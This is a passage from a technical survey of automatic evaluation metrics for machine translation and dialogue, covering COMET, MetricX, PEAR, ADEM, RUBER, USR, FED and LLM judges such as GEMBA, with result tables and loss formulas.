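and the same formula with *s* in place of *r* is added to it. The loss is zero once the worse translation is farther away than the better one by at least the margin $\epsilon$. With a margin of 1 and distances of 1.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5, so training pushes the two apart. To score a single translation, the program takes the harmonic mean *f* of its distances to the source and the reference and converts it into a similarity, 1/(1 + *f*). A translation at distance 2 from the source and 1 from the reference has *f* = 4/3 and scores 0.43.

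The table gives segment-level Kendall correlations on WMT's 2019 data, averaged over eight language pairs from English and seven into English. BERTScore in the table uses the same encoder as COMET.

| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.359 | 0.215 |
| chrF | 0.446 | 0.253 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.484 | 0.326 |
| BERTScore | 0.497 | 0.304 |
| BLEURT | – | 0.325 |
| COMET-HTER | 0.503 | 0.287 |
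| COMET-MQM | 0.521 | 0.307 |
| COMET-RANK | 0.587 | 0.333 |

COMET-RANK was far ahead on translations from English. It was only just ahead of YiSi-1, which was not trained on ratings, on translations into English, and the other two COMET models were behind. COMET-RANK was the only COMET model trained on the kind of ratings used in the test, so its lead over the other two doesn't prove that ranking is the better training method. COMET-22, the later version that became a standard baseline, was trained by regression on DA scores.

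To find out what the source contributes, Rei and colleagues trained COMET-RANK with and without it, using only translations from English. Including the source raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.05 for translations from English and by 0.11 to 0.16 for translations into English. The second gain arose partly because the version without the source received no English in this training, while the other received English in every source sentence.

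### Versions without a reference, and versions that mark errors

CometKiwi, from 2022, scores translations without a reference. Lavie and colleagues describe it as working much like BLEURT, except that it encodes the output together with the source. Joint encoding lets the model relate "Spanish" directly to "italiano", whereas COMET compares only one summary vector per text. CometKiwi was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22.

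When a metric has no reference translation, its encoder has to supply all the knowledge of both languages, so a larger encoder may help. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) lists results for CometKiwi with 560 million and 10.5 billion parameters on WMT's 2024 MQM data. Soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems rose from 73.3% with the smaller model to 85.4% with the larger one, but accuracy on single translations rose only from 54.7% to 55.2%.

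Models of that size need a lot of computation to score millions of sentences. In *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2026) trained a version of COMET that predicts a score and its likely error after the early layers, so a program can stop there if the predicted error is small enough. This halved the computation with very little loss of accuracy. The error predictions can also help decide which translations to send to a human rater.

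xCOMET, which Nuno Guerreiro and colleagues published in 2024, predicts a score and labels each token as correct or as part of an error of a given severity. These labels can show a translator what to fix, which a single score can't. In "I don't speak Spanish!", it might label "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor one. A program can turn such labels into a penalty, as in MQM. Training the model to label errors requires translations in which people have marked the errors, and these exist for far fewer languages than DA scores do.

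*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents GemSpanEval, a fine-tuned version of Google's open language model Gemma 3 that writes out a list of errors instead of labelling tokens. A list can be ambiguous, because a program has to find each error in the translation, and a comma or a short word may occur several times. In WMT's 2024 English–German data, 21% of the marked errors were ambiguous in this way. GemSpanEval therefore adds neighbouring words until the passage is unique. Juraska and colleagues found it competitive with xCOMET at locating errors.

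### MetricX: larger models and mixed ratings

Google's MetricX is a regression metric like COMET, but it is built on a larger model. Versions up to MetricX-24 used mT5, a multilingual model with up to 13 billion parameters, and MetricX-25 uses the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Gemma normally generates text one token at a time, but Juraska and colleagues converted it into an encoder, averaged its token vectors and added a layer that outputs a score.

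Much of the work on MetricX has gone into combining different kinds of human ratings. DA scores are plentiful, while the professionals' MQM scores cover few language pairs. MetricX-25 trains first on standardised DA scores from 2015 to 2023, then on a mix of unstandardised DA scores and MQM scores from 2020 to 2023. A label in the input specifies which kind of score to predict, so one model can produce both. ESA scores existed for only one year, so DA scores are used in their place, since both scales run from 0 to 100.

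Mixing the two kinds of scores in the second stage, instead of using only MQM scores, raised average system-level accuracy on nine ESA language pairs from 85.7% to 87.1%, with no loss on single translations.

MetricX also trains on a small number of artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, texts with missing content and sentences without their final punctuation. Systems at WMT rarely produce such translations, so a metric trained only on WMT output might score them far too high.

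The input to MetricX-25 also includes the source and target languages and, where it matters, the country. These labels can identify a translation from American to British English, for example, where "colour" is correct and leaving most of the sentence unchanged is not an error.

The table compares the two latest versions on WMT's 2024 MQM data. It shows tie-calibrated accuracy for single translations and soft pairwise accuracy for systems, both as percentages.

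| | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, single translations | 53.2 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| MetricX-25, single translations | 55.5 | 69.1 | 57.7 |
| MetricX-24, systems | 87.4 | 79.9 | 89.7 |
| MetricX-25, systems | 85.8 | 77.0 | 92.0 |

The new version scored single translations more accurately in all three language pairs but ranked systems less accurately in two of them. The improvement may be slightly overstated because Juraska and colleagues used the same 2024 data to decide when to stop training. They also had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

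### Training on pairs

A regression metric learns to predict each score separately, so it can reduce its error without getting better at choosing between translations. For example, it might learn to recognise difficult source sentences, as the source-only sentinel does. Comparing two translations of the same source prevents this. If the same rater scored both, subtracting one score from the other also cancels that rater's strictness, but not the random error.

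The earlier metrics BEER and COMET-RANK were trained on pairs of translations. MT-Ranker, from 2024, takes a pair as input and predicts only which translation is better. It cannot indicate a tie or the size of the difference.

Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, borrowed the reward model from the training of chatbots. A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to give the preferred one a higher number, the reward. ReMedy's input *x* is the source and, if there is one, the reference. For a better translation $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, with human scores $h^+$ and $h^-$, the loss is

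$$L_{bt} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big), \qquad m = h^+ - h^-$$

where *r* is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Without the margin *m*, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength from the results of contests. If the two rewards differ by 1, the loss without a margin is 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is 0.69, so training pushes the rewards farther apart when people saw a larger difference.

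This loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so nothing in it keeps the rewards themselves from drifting. In Tan and Monz's first attempt, they rose to an average of 17. A second term therefore penalises any reward outside the range from −3 to 3:

$$L = L_{bt} + 0.1\,\big(\max(r-3,\,0)^2 + \max(-3-r,\,0)^2\big)$$

In the 2-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average to 1.3 and raised accuracy, averaged over systems and single translations, from 65.9% to 72.9%. The margin had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy by 0.3 points on single translations and lowering it by 1.1 points on systems.

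ReMedy trains on pairs of translations but scores each translation on its own. With the same encoder as COMET-22, it reached 85.8% system-level accuracy on WMT's 2022 MQM data, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22, and 55.4% segment-level accuracy, compared with 54.5%. Part of the gain comes from the training data rather than the loss, because Tan and Monz also trained ReMedy on MQM scores, which COMET-22 did not use. Their largest model, with 9 billion parameters, reached 60.2% segment-level accuracy on the 2024 MQM data, compared with 58.5% for MetricX-24. On that year's ESA data, it did slightly worse than MetricX and xCOMET, mostly because of Hindi and Icelandic.

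PEAR keeps the pair at the scoring stage too. It takes the source *s* and two translations *a* and *b* in one sequence and predicts the signed difference in quality, $\hat\Delta_{ab}$, without a reference. The target $\Delta^*_{ab}$ is the human score of *a* minus that of *b*. If a rater gave "I don't speak Spanish!" 25 points and the correct translation 100, the target is −75. Swapping the two should only change the sign, so the loss has a second term that penalises any other change:

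$$L = \ell_\delta\big(\hat\Delta_{ab} - \Delta^*_{ab}\big) + \lambda\,\big(\hat\Delta_{ab} + \hat\Delta_{ba}\big)^2$$

The Huber loss $\ell_\delta$ is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of a few outlier ratings. If PEAR predicted −60 in one order and 50 in the other, the second term would be $100\lambda$.

For each version of PEAR, Proietti and colleagues used the same encoder and data to train a baseline that scores one translation at a time. ReMedy lacked this comparison. The table gives the average of system-level and segment-level accuracy on WMT's 2024 MQM data, in per cent. The "extra data" are MQM annotations that GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote for languages without human annotations.

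| Parameters | Extra data | One translation at a time | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | no | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| 560 million | yes | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| 3.5 billion | no | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| 3.5 billion | yes | 69.4 | 70.1 |

Working with pairs added a modest 0.7 to 1.0 points each time, more than making the model six times as large did. *PEAR* also reports 64.0% for CometKiwi at 560 million parameters, so the baseline of the same size was already 4.6 points better. Newer data and a different training procedure evidently mattered more than the pairs. The 13-billion-parameter MetricX-24, used without references, still scored highest, at 71.4%.

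Comparing every pair of *N* systems takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 190 for 20 systems. PEAR can avoid this by comparing each system with one fixed translation of the source. Proietti and colleagues first used the human reference as the fixed translation and then the output of six translation systems, one of them very poor. PEAR's rank among the metrics hardly changed, so the fixed translation does not have to be good.

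PEAR's predictions also differ from those of other strong metrics. Its predicted differences correlated with MetricX-24's at about 0.71 for English–German but only 0.26 for Japanese–Chinese, although both metrics agree well with human ratings. Proietti and colleagues do not know why. PEAR may detect errors that the others miss, or it may be sensitive to something largely unrelated to quality.

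## Metrics for dialogue, where there is no single right reply

Good translations of a sentence may share few words, but they all mean roughly the same thing, while good replies to a message can also differ in meaning. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who asks, "Do you want to watch a movie today?" Three sensible replies are "Sure, Avengers infinity war is out.", "I didn't finish my assignment." and "Yeah, but will it rain tonight?" No two of them share a word, so if one is the reference, BLEU gives the other two a score of zero. Comparing word vectors doesn't solve the problem, because the replies are an acceptance, a refusal and a question, not paraphrases of one another.

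Whether a reply can replace the reference also depends on the preceding conversation. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017), one speaker asks, "Why don't we go see a movie?" Both "Nah, let's do something active." and "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" are good replies. If the speaker had instead asked whether the other person had heard of any good movies recently, only the second would make sense. A metric that compares the reply only with the reference would give the same score after either question.

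It is also hard for a dialogue metric to accept many different good replies without rewarding generic replies that fit almost anywhere, such as "I don't know." That reply is rarely wrong, but a chatbot that gives it to everything is useless.

### Translation metrics applied to chatbots

Researchers nevertheless used BLEU for chatbots for years. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether BLEU scores agreed with people's ratings. They took 20 English conversations from each of two sources, casual exchanges on Twitter and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help one another with technical problems. Each conversation had five possible next replies: one written by a person, three produced by dialogue systems, and one picked at random from elsewhere in the data. Volunteers from a computer science department rated the 100 replies from each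 source from 1 to 5 for how appropriate they were.

The table gives Spearman correlations with the ratings of 23 volunteers. Greedy matching works much like BERTScore but with fixed word vectors. The average-vector metric compares the mean of each reply's word vectors.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to bigrams | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four tokens | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
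| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Average vector | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half the volunteers with the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. The Twitter correlations were mostly weak, and with only 100 replies, each has a margin of error of nearly 0.2. Even the highest resulted from the data's formatting, because every utterance began with a speaker marker and BLEU counted these markers as matching words. When Lowe and colleagues removed the markers a year later, the correlation for BLEU up to bigrams fell from 0.36 to 0.07, and none of the word-overlap metrics still correlated significantly with the ratings.

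The vector metrics could also have misled a researcher comparing two systems. On Ubuntu, the average-vector metric scored one retrieval system at 0.650 and a simpler one at 0.571, a difference far larger than the margin of error of 0.003. But on the same data, the metric's correlation with people's ratings was −0.14. Liu and colleagues suggest that such metrics mostly measure whether a reply is on topic.

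Nonsense can also score well on word overlap. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, tested a reply made of the ten most common tokens in a dataset, ". i the , that a to it is of". This reply, given to every message, scored 25.6 on a standard overlap measure, 3.6 points more than a trained dialogue system.

Liu and colleagues hoped that an evaluator learned from data would do better. They also thought that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write them, in which case researchers would always need human evaluation.

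### PARADISE: predicting users' satisfaction

A trained evaluator already existed for dialogue in which the user has a specific task. When someone calls a system to find a train, for example, an evaluator can check whether the caller got the right train without needing a reference for each reply. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) used this check to predict how satisfied users would be.

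They first list the items that the caller and the system have to exchange, such as the departure city, the arrival city and the time of the train. After the conversation, they compare the values exchanged with the correct ones. If *P(A)* is the share of values that agree, and *P(E)* the share that would agree by chance, task success is

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

This score is 1 if every value is right and 0 if the system does no better than chance. Correcting for chance makes tasks of different difficulty more comparable, since a system is more likely to guess the right city from a list of four than from a list of 400.

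A conversation can succeed and still be exhausting, so the formula subtracts costs $c_i$. These might include the number of utterances or the number of "repairs", utterances spent on correcting a misunderstanding:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ standardises each measure, as WMT does with raters' scores, to put them all on one scale. Users fill in a satisfaction survey after their conversations, and a linear regression finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict their answers, which makes PARADISE an early supervised metric.

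Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 users of two train timetable systems. System A asks callers to confirm each item separately, while system B works its guess into the next question. The regression gives

$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs})$$

The total number of utterances is left out of the score because it varies closely with the number of repairs. Suppose two callers both find the right train, one after ten repair utterances with system A and the other after a single utterance with system B that was half repair and half new information. The conversation with system A scores 0.83, and the one with system B scores 1.43. System A completes the task more often, but system B also has the higher average score because callers in this example mind repairs more than failures.

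*Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999) applied the method to TOOT, a real system that gave train times by telephone. Speech recognition quality predicted satisfaction best, followed by task success (weight 0.33) and elapsed time (weight −0.14). Developers can use such weights to estimate satisfaction without another survey, but Walker and colleagues warned against applying them to other systems or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests that give some support to this warning. Researchers fitted the regression on one system and applied it to another, and it worked much better on data from TOOT than on data from a system called ANNIE.

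PARADISE correctly penalizes "I don't know". If a timetable system gives this reply to a caller who asks for a departure time, one value stays missing, the task-success score κ falls, and the caller probably has to ask again. The method can do this because the task defines what each reply should achieve, but casual conversation has no list of values to exchange.

### ADEM: learning from ratings of single replies

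ADEM, the metric that Lowe and colleagues built for casual conversation, learns to predict the rating a person would give to a reply. Their data contained 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations. As in the 2016 study, the replies came from human writers, two retrieval systems and a system that generated text. Crowdworkers rated each reply once, from 1 to 5, for overall quality.

An encoder turns the conversation so far, the reference and the reply into vectors **c**, **r** and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word and updates a vector as it goes. One such network produces a vector for each utterance, and a second combines these into a vector for the whole conversation. Lowe and colleagues had trained the encoder as part of a dialogue system that predicted the next utterance, so it needed no ratings. The score is

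$$\text{score}(c, r, \hat r) = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{\top} M\, \hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{r}^{\top} N\, \hat{\mathbf{r}} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

where *α* and *β* are constants that bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. The matrices *M* and *N* are the only part that learns from the ratings, by reducing the squared difference between score and rating.

The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and the second how well it fits the reference. Because of *M*, a reply can score well on the first term without resembling the conversation. Suppose vectors had two coordinates, with the question at (1, 0) and a suitable answer at (0, 1). Their inner product is 0, but if *M* has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, it pairs this kind of question with this kind of answer, and the first term is 1.

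On 616 held-out replies, ADEM's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.436, compared with 0.147 for ROUGE, 0.073 for BLEU and 0.021 for METEOR. The correlation was 0.363 using only the conversation and 0.360 using only the reference, so each provided information the other lacked. The system-level correlation was 0.954, but it was calculated from only four sources of replies, one of them human.

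Developers need a metric that works on systems that do not exist yet. To test whether ADEM does, Lowe and colleagues left each source of replies out of the training data in turn and scored only the replies from that source. The average correlation fell to 0.130, and for one of the retrieval systems it was 0.027. Part of the drop may come from looking at a single source, because the correlation then doesn't reflect how well a metric separates good sources from bad ones. Even so, the result only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that ADEM generalises to new systems.

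People often rate a generic reply such as "I don't know" well because nothing about it is wrong, and a model that predicts their ratings will do the same. Lowe and colleagues had considered asking crowdworkers how informative a reply was, but asked only for overall quality because the crowdworkers agreed too little about informativeness. In one example, somebody on Twitter asks a friend whether the oysters were worth the wait. ADEM gave the highest of its four scores, 3.4, to "i'm not sure. i just don't know what to do with it.", which the human rater had given 3. It gave "they were!" only 3.1, although the human rater had given that reply 5.

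### Small changes that misled ADEM

Sai and colleagues tested ADEM on another set of Twitter conversations, whose replies had all received an average of at least 4 out of 5 from three crowdworkers. ADEM gave these good replies 2.75 on average. The researchers then damaged the replies or swapped them for stock phrases:

| Reply | Average score | Scored above the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 2.75 | – |
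| Real reply, word order reversed | 2.75 | 49% |
| Real reply, words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Real reply, nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| Earlier conversation repeated as the reply | 3.03 | – |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 2.65 | – |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

Reversing the words did not change ADEM's average score, and one cheerful phrase scored higher than the real reply in most conversations. For the invitation to watch a movie, with "will it rain tonight?" as the reference, ADEM gave the Avengers reply 2.37 and an exact copy of the reference 2.22. Of the six versions tested, "? tonight rain it will" scored highest, at 2.70.

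The formula explains part of this. For a fixed conversation and reference, everything except $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is constant, so the score has the form

$$\mathbf{a}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{r}} - b$$

The metric's score is linear in the reply's vector. If two good replies score 4, any reply whose vector lies halfway between theirs must also score 4, regardless of its content. A reply whose vector points in a generally favourable direction can score well in many conversations, which may be why "fantastic! how are you?" did.

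It is less clear why the scores cluster so tightly. Sai and colleagues found that the reply vectors point in similar directions, which they attribute to ADEM's use of multiplication. But the encoder was fixed before ADEM was trained on any ratings, so the scoring formula can't have made the vectors similar. Lowe and colleagues' simpler explanation is that squared error penalises wrong extreme predictions heavily and so favours scores near the average. That would explain why ADEM avoids extreme scores, but not why it is insensitive to word order.

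Sai and colleagues also searched a large collection of customer-service tweets for replies that ADEM would score highly. People rated 250 of these top-scoring replies at an average of 1.9 out of 5. This weakness did not show in ADEM's correlation of 0.436 with human ratings on ordinary replies, because the test set contained few replies of the kinds that misled the metric.

### RUBER: telling the real reply from a random one

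Ratings are expensive, but recorded conversations are plentiful, and each one shows which reply a person actually gave. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, used this as training data. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of messages and replies from Douban, a Chinese online forum. For each message *q* with its real reply *r*, a program also picked a random reply $r^-$ from elsewhere in the data. A neural network then learned a score $s_U$ by minimising

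$$J = \max\{0,\; \Delta - s_U(q, r) + s_U(q, r^-)\}$$

As with COMET-RANK, the loss is zero once the better candidate leads by the margin Δ. No person has to rate anything.

RUBER combines $s_U$ with a second score, $s_R$, which measures the reply's similarity to the reference. To compute $s_R$, it represents each text by the largest and smallest values of its word vectors in each coordinate, joined into one vector, and takes the cosine between the two results. It rescales $s_U$ and $s_R$ to between 0 and 1 before combining them, for example by averaging.

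Tao and colleagues had nine volunteers rate replies from two systems as bad, borderline or good. One system retrieved existing replies by keyword, and the other generated new ones. The table gives Pearson correlations with the ratings.

| Metric | Retrieval system | Generating system |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to bigrams | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Vector similarity to the reference ($s_R$) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
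| Vector similarity to the message | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Trained scorer ($s_U$) | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| RUBER, average of $s_R$ and $s_U$ | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| RUBER, lower of the two | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| RUBER, higher of the two | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Agreement between volunteers, average | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Most of the metric's performance came from the trained scorer, and comparison with the reference added a little. Taking the higher of the two scores worked worst, even though it allows for good replies that are quite unlike the reference, apparently because too many bad replies score well on one of the two.

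These results suggest that judging replies is easier than writing them. Tao and colleagues point out that a network that scores replies is easier to train than one that writes them. But their scorer only had to agree with volunteers about two fairly weak systems, and stronger systems would be harder to judge.

$s_U$ gives "I don't know" a middling score because the reply is so common. It appears in training as the random reply about as often as the real one, so training lowers its score about as often as it raises it. The final RUBER score also depends on the reference, so "I don't know" scores higher when the original forum reply was similarly uninformative.

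### USR: separate scores for separate qualities

In 2020, Mehri and Eskenazi introduced USR, a metric that needs no reference. They further trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on conversations of the kind to be scored, and USR uses it in two ways.

The first measures whether a reply is natural and understandable. The program hides one word of the reply at a time and records the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden word, using the conversation and the rest of the reply. It adds these up over the whole reply:

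$$\sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid c,\; r \text{ without } r_i)$$

"I don't know" scores very high on a metric that rates a reply by how easily each word can be guessed from the others. Its words are easy to guess, and a short reply has few words that can lower its score.

The second is a retrieval score. RoBERTa learns to classify a reply as the real one or a random one, and the score is the probability it gives to "real". Mehri and Eskenazi argue that generic replies will get about 0.5, since they appear on both sides equally often. One can make this precise. If the training data has equal numbers of real and random replies, the best possible classifier gives a reply *r* in context *x* the probability

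$$P(\text{real} \mid x, r) = \frac{p(r \mid x)}{p(r \mid x) + p(r)}$$

where $p(r \mid x)$ is how often people reply this way in this context, and $p(r)$ how often they do so in general. If people say "I don't know" after this message as often as after any other, the result is 0.5. A reply that is 99 times more common after this message than elsewhere gets 0.99. The score therefore measures how specific a reply is to its context, which puts the dull reply above an irrelevant one and below a relevant, specific one.

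Ranking more specific replies higher is usually right, but not always. If someone asks when the last train leaves and the other person doesn't know, "I don't know" is the best answer. An invented departure time would score higher because it is more specific to the question.

USR uses a regression to combine its separate scores into one. Mehri and Eskenazi had six dialogue researchers rate replies for five qualities and for overall quality, then fitted weights that predict the overall rating from the other five. USR applies the same weights to its automatic scores. Mehri and Eskenazi call USR unsupervised, and its underlying models were trained without ratings, but the weights were fitted to the researchers' ratings. The weights therefore also reflect the raters' preferences. One researcher put most emphasis on naturalness, while another cared more about whether a reply used the facts provided.

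The tests used 60 conversations from each of two collections. In Topical-Chat, people discuss a given fact, and in PersonaChat, they play a character based on a short description. The table gives Spearman correlations with the overall ratings of single replies.

| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| USR, hidden words only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
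| USR, retrieval score only | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| USR, combined | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| One researcher with another | 0.72 | 0.66 |

USR's ranking of the sources of replies also matched the human ranking exactly in both collections. But one collection had only five sources and the other four, and each included a human writer who scored far above the systems. Mehri and Eskenazi used the same human ratings to choose which automatic score to use for each quality, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. They recommend using USR alongside human evaluation to choose between versions of a system during development, and advise against using it to claim that one method is better than another.

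### Do random replies teach more than the topic?

The retrieval score could in principle reflect anything that makes a reply more likely in its context, including logic and tone, but a model can separate most pairs by topic alone. This is because a random reply from a large collection is nearly always about something else. After "Do you want to watch a movie today?", the reply "I loved how it ended." is on topic but makes no sense. Random sampling would almost never supply such an example, so training does little to teach the model to recognise one.

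RUBER's results suggest that the trained scorer learned at least something beyond shared vocabulary. The retrieval system picks replies by keyword, so most of its replies are probably on topic. On those replies, plain vector similarity to the message correlated with people's ratings at 0.23, and the trained scorer at 0.43. On the generating system, whose replies may have strayed further, the correlations were closer, at 0.38 for vector similarity and 0.41 for the trained scorer.

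USR's results are less encouraging. On PersonaChat, the retrieval score correlated at 0.56 with ratings of whether a reply fitted the conversation and at 0.63 with ratings of whether it used the character's description. Its correlation with ratings of how interesting the reply was fell to 0.26 (Spearman) and 0.06 (Pearson). On Topical-Chat, the Spearman correlation with interest was higher, at 0.49. But BERTScore, which has no specific way to detect dullness, reached 0.41 there, perhaps because replies that used the given fact were both relevant and interesting. Testing replies that were on topic but wrong would answer the question more directly, but neither study did this.

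### FED: would the user complain?

Another way to judge a reply is to look at what people say next. If the answer is "That's really boring", the reply was probably dull. Real users seldom give such clear feedback, so a second metric from the same researchers, in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020), estimates how likely the feedback would be. It uses DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from the website Reddit. For each quality, Mehri and Eskenazi wrote a few positive follow-ups $p_i$ and negative ones $n_i$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the log-probability that DialoGPT gives to a follow-up after the conversation *c* and reply *r*, the score is

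$$\text{FED} = \sum_i \mathcal{D}(c + r,\, p_i) - \sum_i \mathcal{D}(c + r,\, n_i)$$

As an invented example, suppose that after "I don't know", "Wow! Very interesting." has a log-probability of −14 and "That's really boring." has −11. The score is the first minus the second, or −3. If the values after the Avengers reply were −12 and −13, its score would be 1. FED could therefore give a dull reply a low score without a reference, ratings or random negatives. The method depends on DialoGPT having learned that dull replies draw complaints, but people often answer "I don't know" with "ok" and leave, which gives the model few complaints to learn from.

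To test FED, the researchers had crowdworkers rate 124 conversations in which one speaker was either a person or one of two chatbots, Mitsuku and Google's Meena. Five people rated each conversation on eight qualities of single replies and ten of the whole conversation. The table shows Spearman correlations between FED's scores and the human ratings for some of these qualities, using the largest version of DialoGPT that the researchers tried.

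| Quality | FED with raters | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|
| **Single reply** | | |
| Interesting | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Relevant | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Understandable | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| **Whole conversation** | | |
| Discusses topics in depth | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Likeable | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Consistent | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Overall | 0.44 | 0.83 |

Mehri and Eskenazi reported higher agreement between raters than there actually was, because before computing it they removed the most deviant of the five ratings as an outlier whenever the five were not identical.

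FED was best at recognising interesting replies, the quality that USR's retrieval score measured worst on PersonaChat, and it hardly measured relevance at all. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute this to what people write on Reddit, where users do remark that something is interesting or boring, but few would write "That is not consistent" and almost nobody praises a reply for being relevant. They also warn that a developer could raise a system's score by making it produce replies that invite the right follow-ups, and they do not consider FED a replacement for human evaluation.

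### From single replies to whole conversations

The ratings collected for FED also show why scoring one reply at a time is not enough. Meena averaged 4.19 out of 5 on single replies, against 3.85 for the human speakers, but on whole conversations the human speakers averaged 4.60 and Meena 4.11. A metric that matched the raters' single-reply scores exactly, then averaged them, would therefore have ranked Meena first. Over a whole conversation, the human speakers were more varied, went deeper into topics and seemed more likeable.

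*FineD-Eval* (2022) scores whole conversations for coherence, likability and depth of topic, using a specialised metric for each. These scores can also be combined into one. The paper reports strong correlations with human ratings, but they were much lower in one group of tests. One suspected reason is that the models cut off long conversations and lose information. *FineD-Eval* suggests adding a component that finds important moments, such as the point where a conversation breaks down. It does not cover consistency, curiosity about the other person or the ability to recover from mistakes, which raters care about and often can't judge from a single reply.

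Progress on whole conversations has been slow since then. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 challenge that tested ten such qualities. The highest average correlation with human judgements was 0.17, and the organisers' own baseline achieved it, ahead of every competing team. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026), large language models prompted to compare calls between people and voice assistants also fell well short of human agreement.

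## Large language models instructed to act as evaluators

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses a text by following written instructions. To have one check the translation "I don't speak Spanish!", which names the wrong language, a developer writes a prompt containing the criteria for a good translation, the Italian source and the translation, and asks for a verdict. This doesn't change the model's weights. COMET has to learn from many thousands of ratings that naming the wrong language is a serious error, whereas the developer of a judge can state this in the prompt and later rewrite the criteria to assess a legal contract or a chatbot's reply.

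Some systems fall between a judge and a trained metric. GemSpanEval lists errors much as a judge does, but it is a supervised metric because Google fine-tuned it on errors that people had marked. Human ratings can also influence a judge whose weights stay fixed. Garland and Berger tried six main prompting strategies for their WMT entry and used earlier human ratings to drop those that were worse at separating good translations from bad ones. A commercial model may also have been trained on published ratings, but outsiders cannot check whether it was.

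### Scores and lists of errors

In 2023, Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann of Microsoft published GEMBA, a prompt for scoring translations with a large language model. Given the two languages, the source, the translation and, if available, a reference, the model scores the translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar), and a program extracts the number from its reply. With OpenAI's GPT-4, GEMBA ordered 89.8% of the system pairs in WMT's 2022 MQM data as the human raters did, compared with 85.0% for the best trained metric, an early version of MetricX. GEMBA was less impressive on individual translations, partly because GPT-4 kept returning the same few scores.

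Developers still use direct scores because they are cheap. Garland and Berger's 2026 entry uses GPT-5.4 to score up to 20 segments per request, without listing errors or giving reasons. Scoring WMT's whole test set took about 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

A single score does not show what is wrong with a translation. For GEMBA-MQM, also from 2023, Kocmi and Federmann had GPT-4 list each error with its category and severity, and a program converted the list into penalty points, as in MQM. AutoMQM, which Patrick Fernandes and colleagues published that year, does the same with Google's PaLM 2 and includes human-annotated translations in the prompt as examples. A translator can check each listed error, but an error the model made up lowers the score as much as a real one.

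An LLM judge can give different answers to the same prompt. Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt's GEMBA v2, from 2025, therefore scores each segment ten times and combines the results. This reduces random error but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, measures how much scores for the same translation vary when given by TransRubric, a judge that lists errors and then gives a score from 0 to 100. TransRubric scored 651 translations between Chinese and English ten times each, and the ten scores had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points. When ten annotators scored each translation once, the figure was 15.6. *Hy-MT3* concludes that the judge is far more consistent than people, but the annotators' figure includes disagreement between ten people, while the judge's figure reflects only variation in one judge's repeated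 scores.

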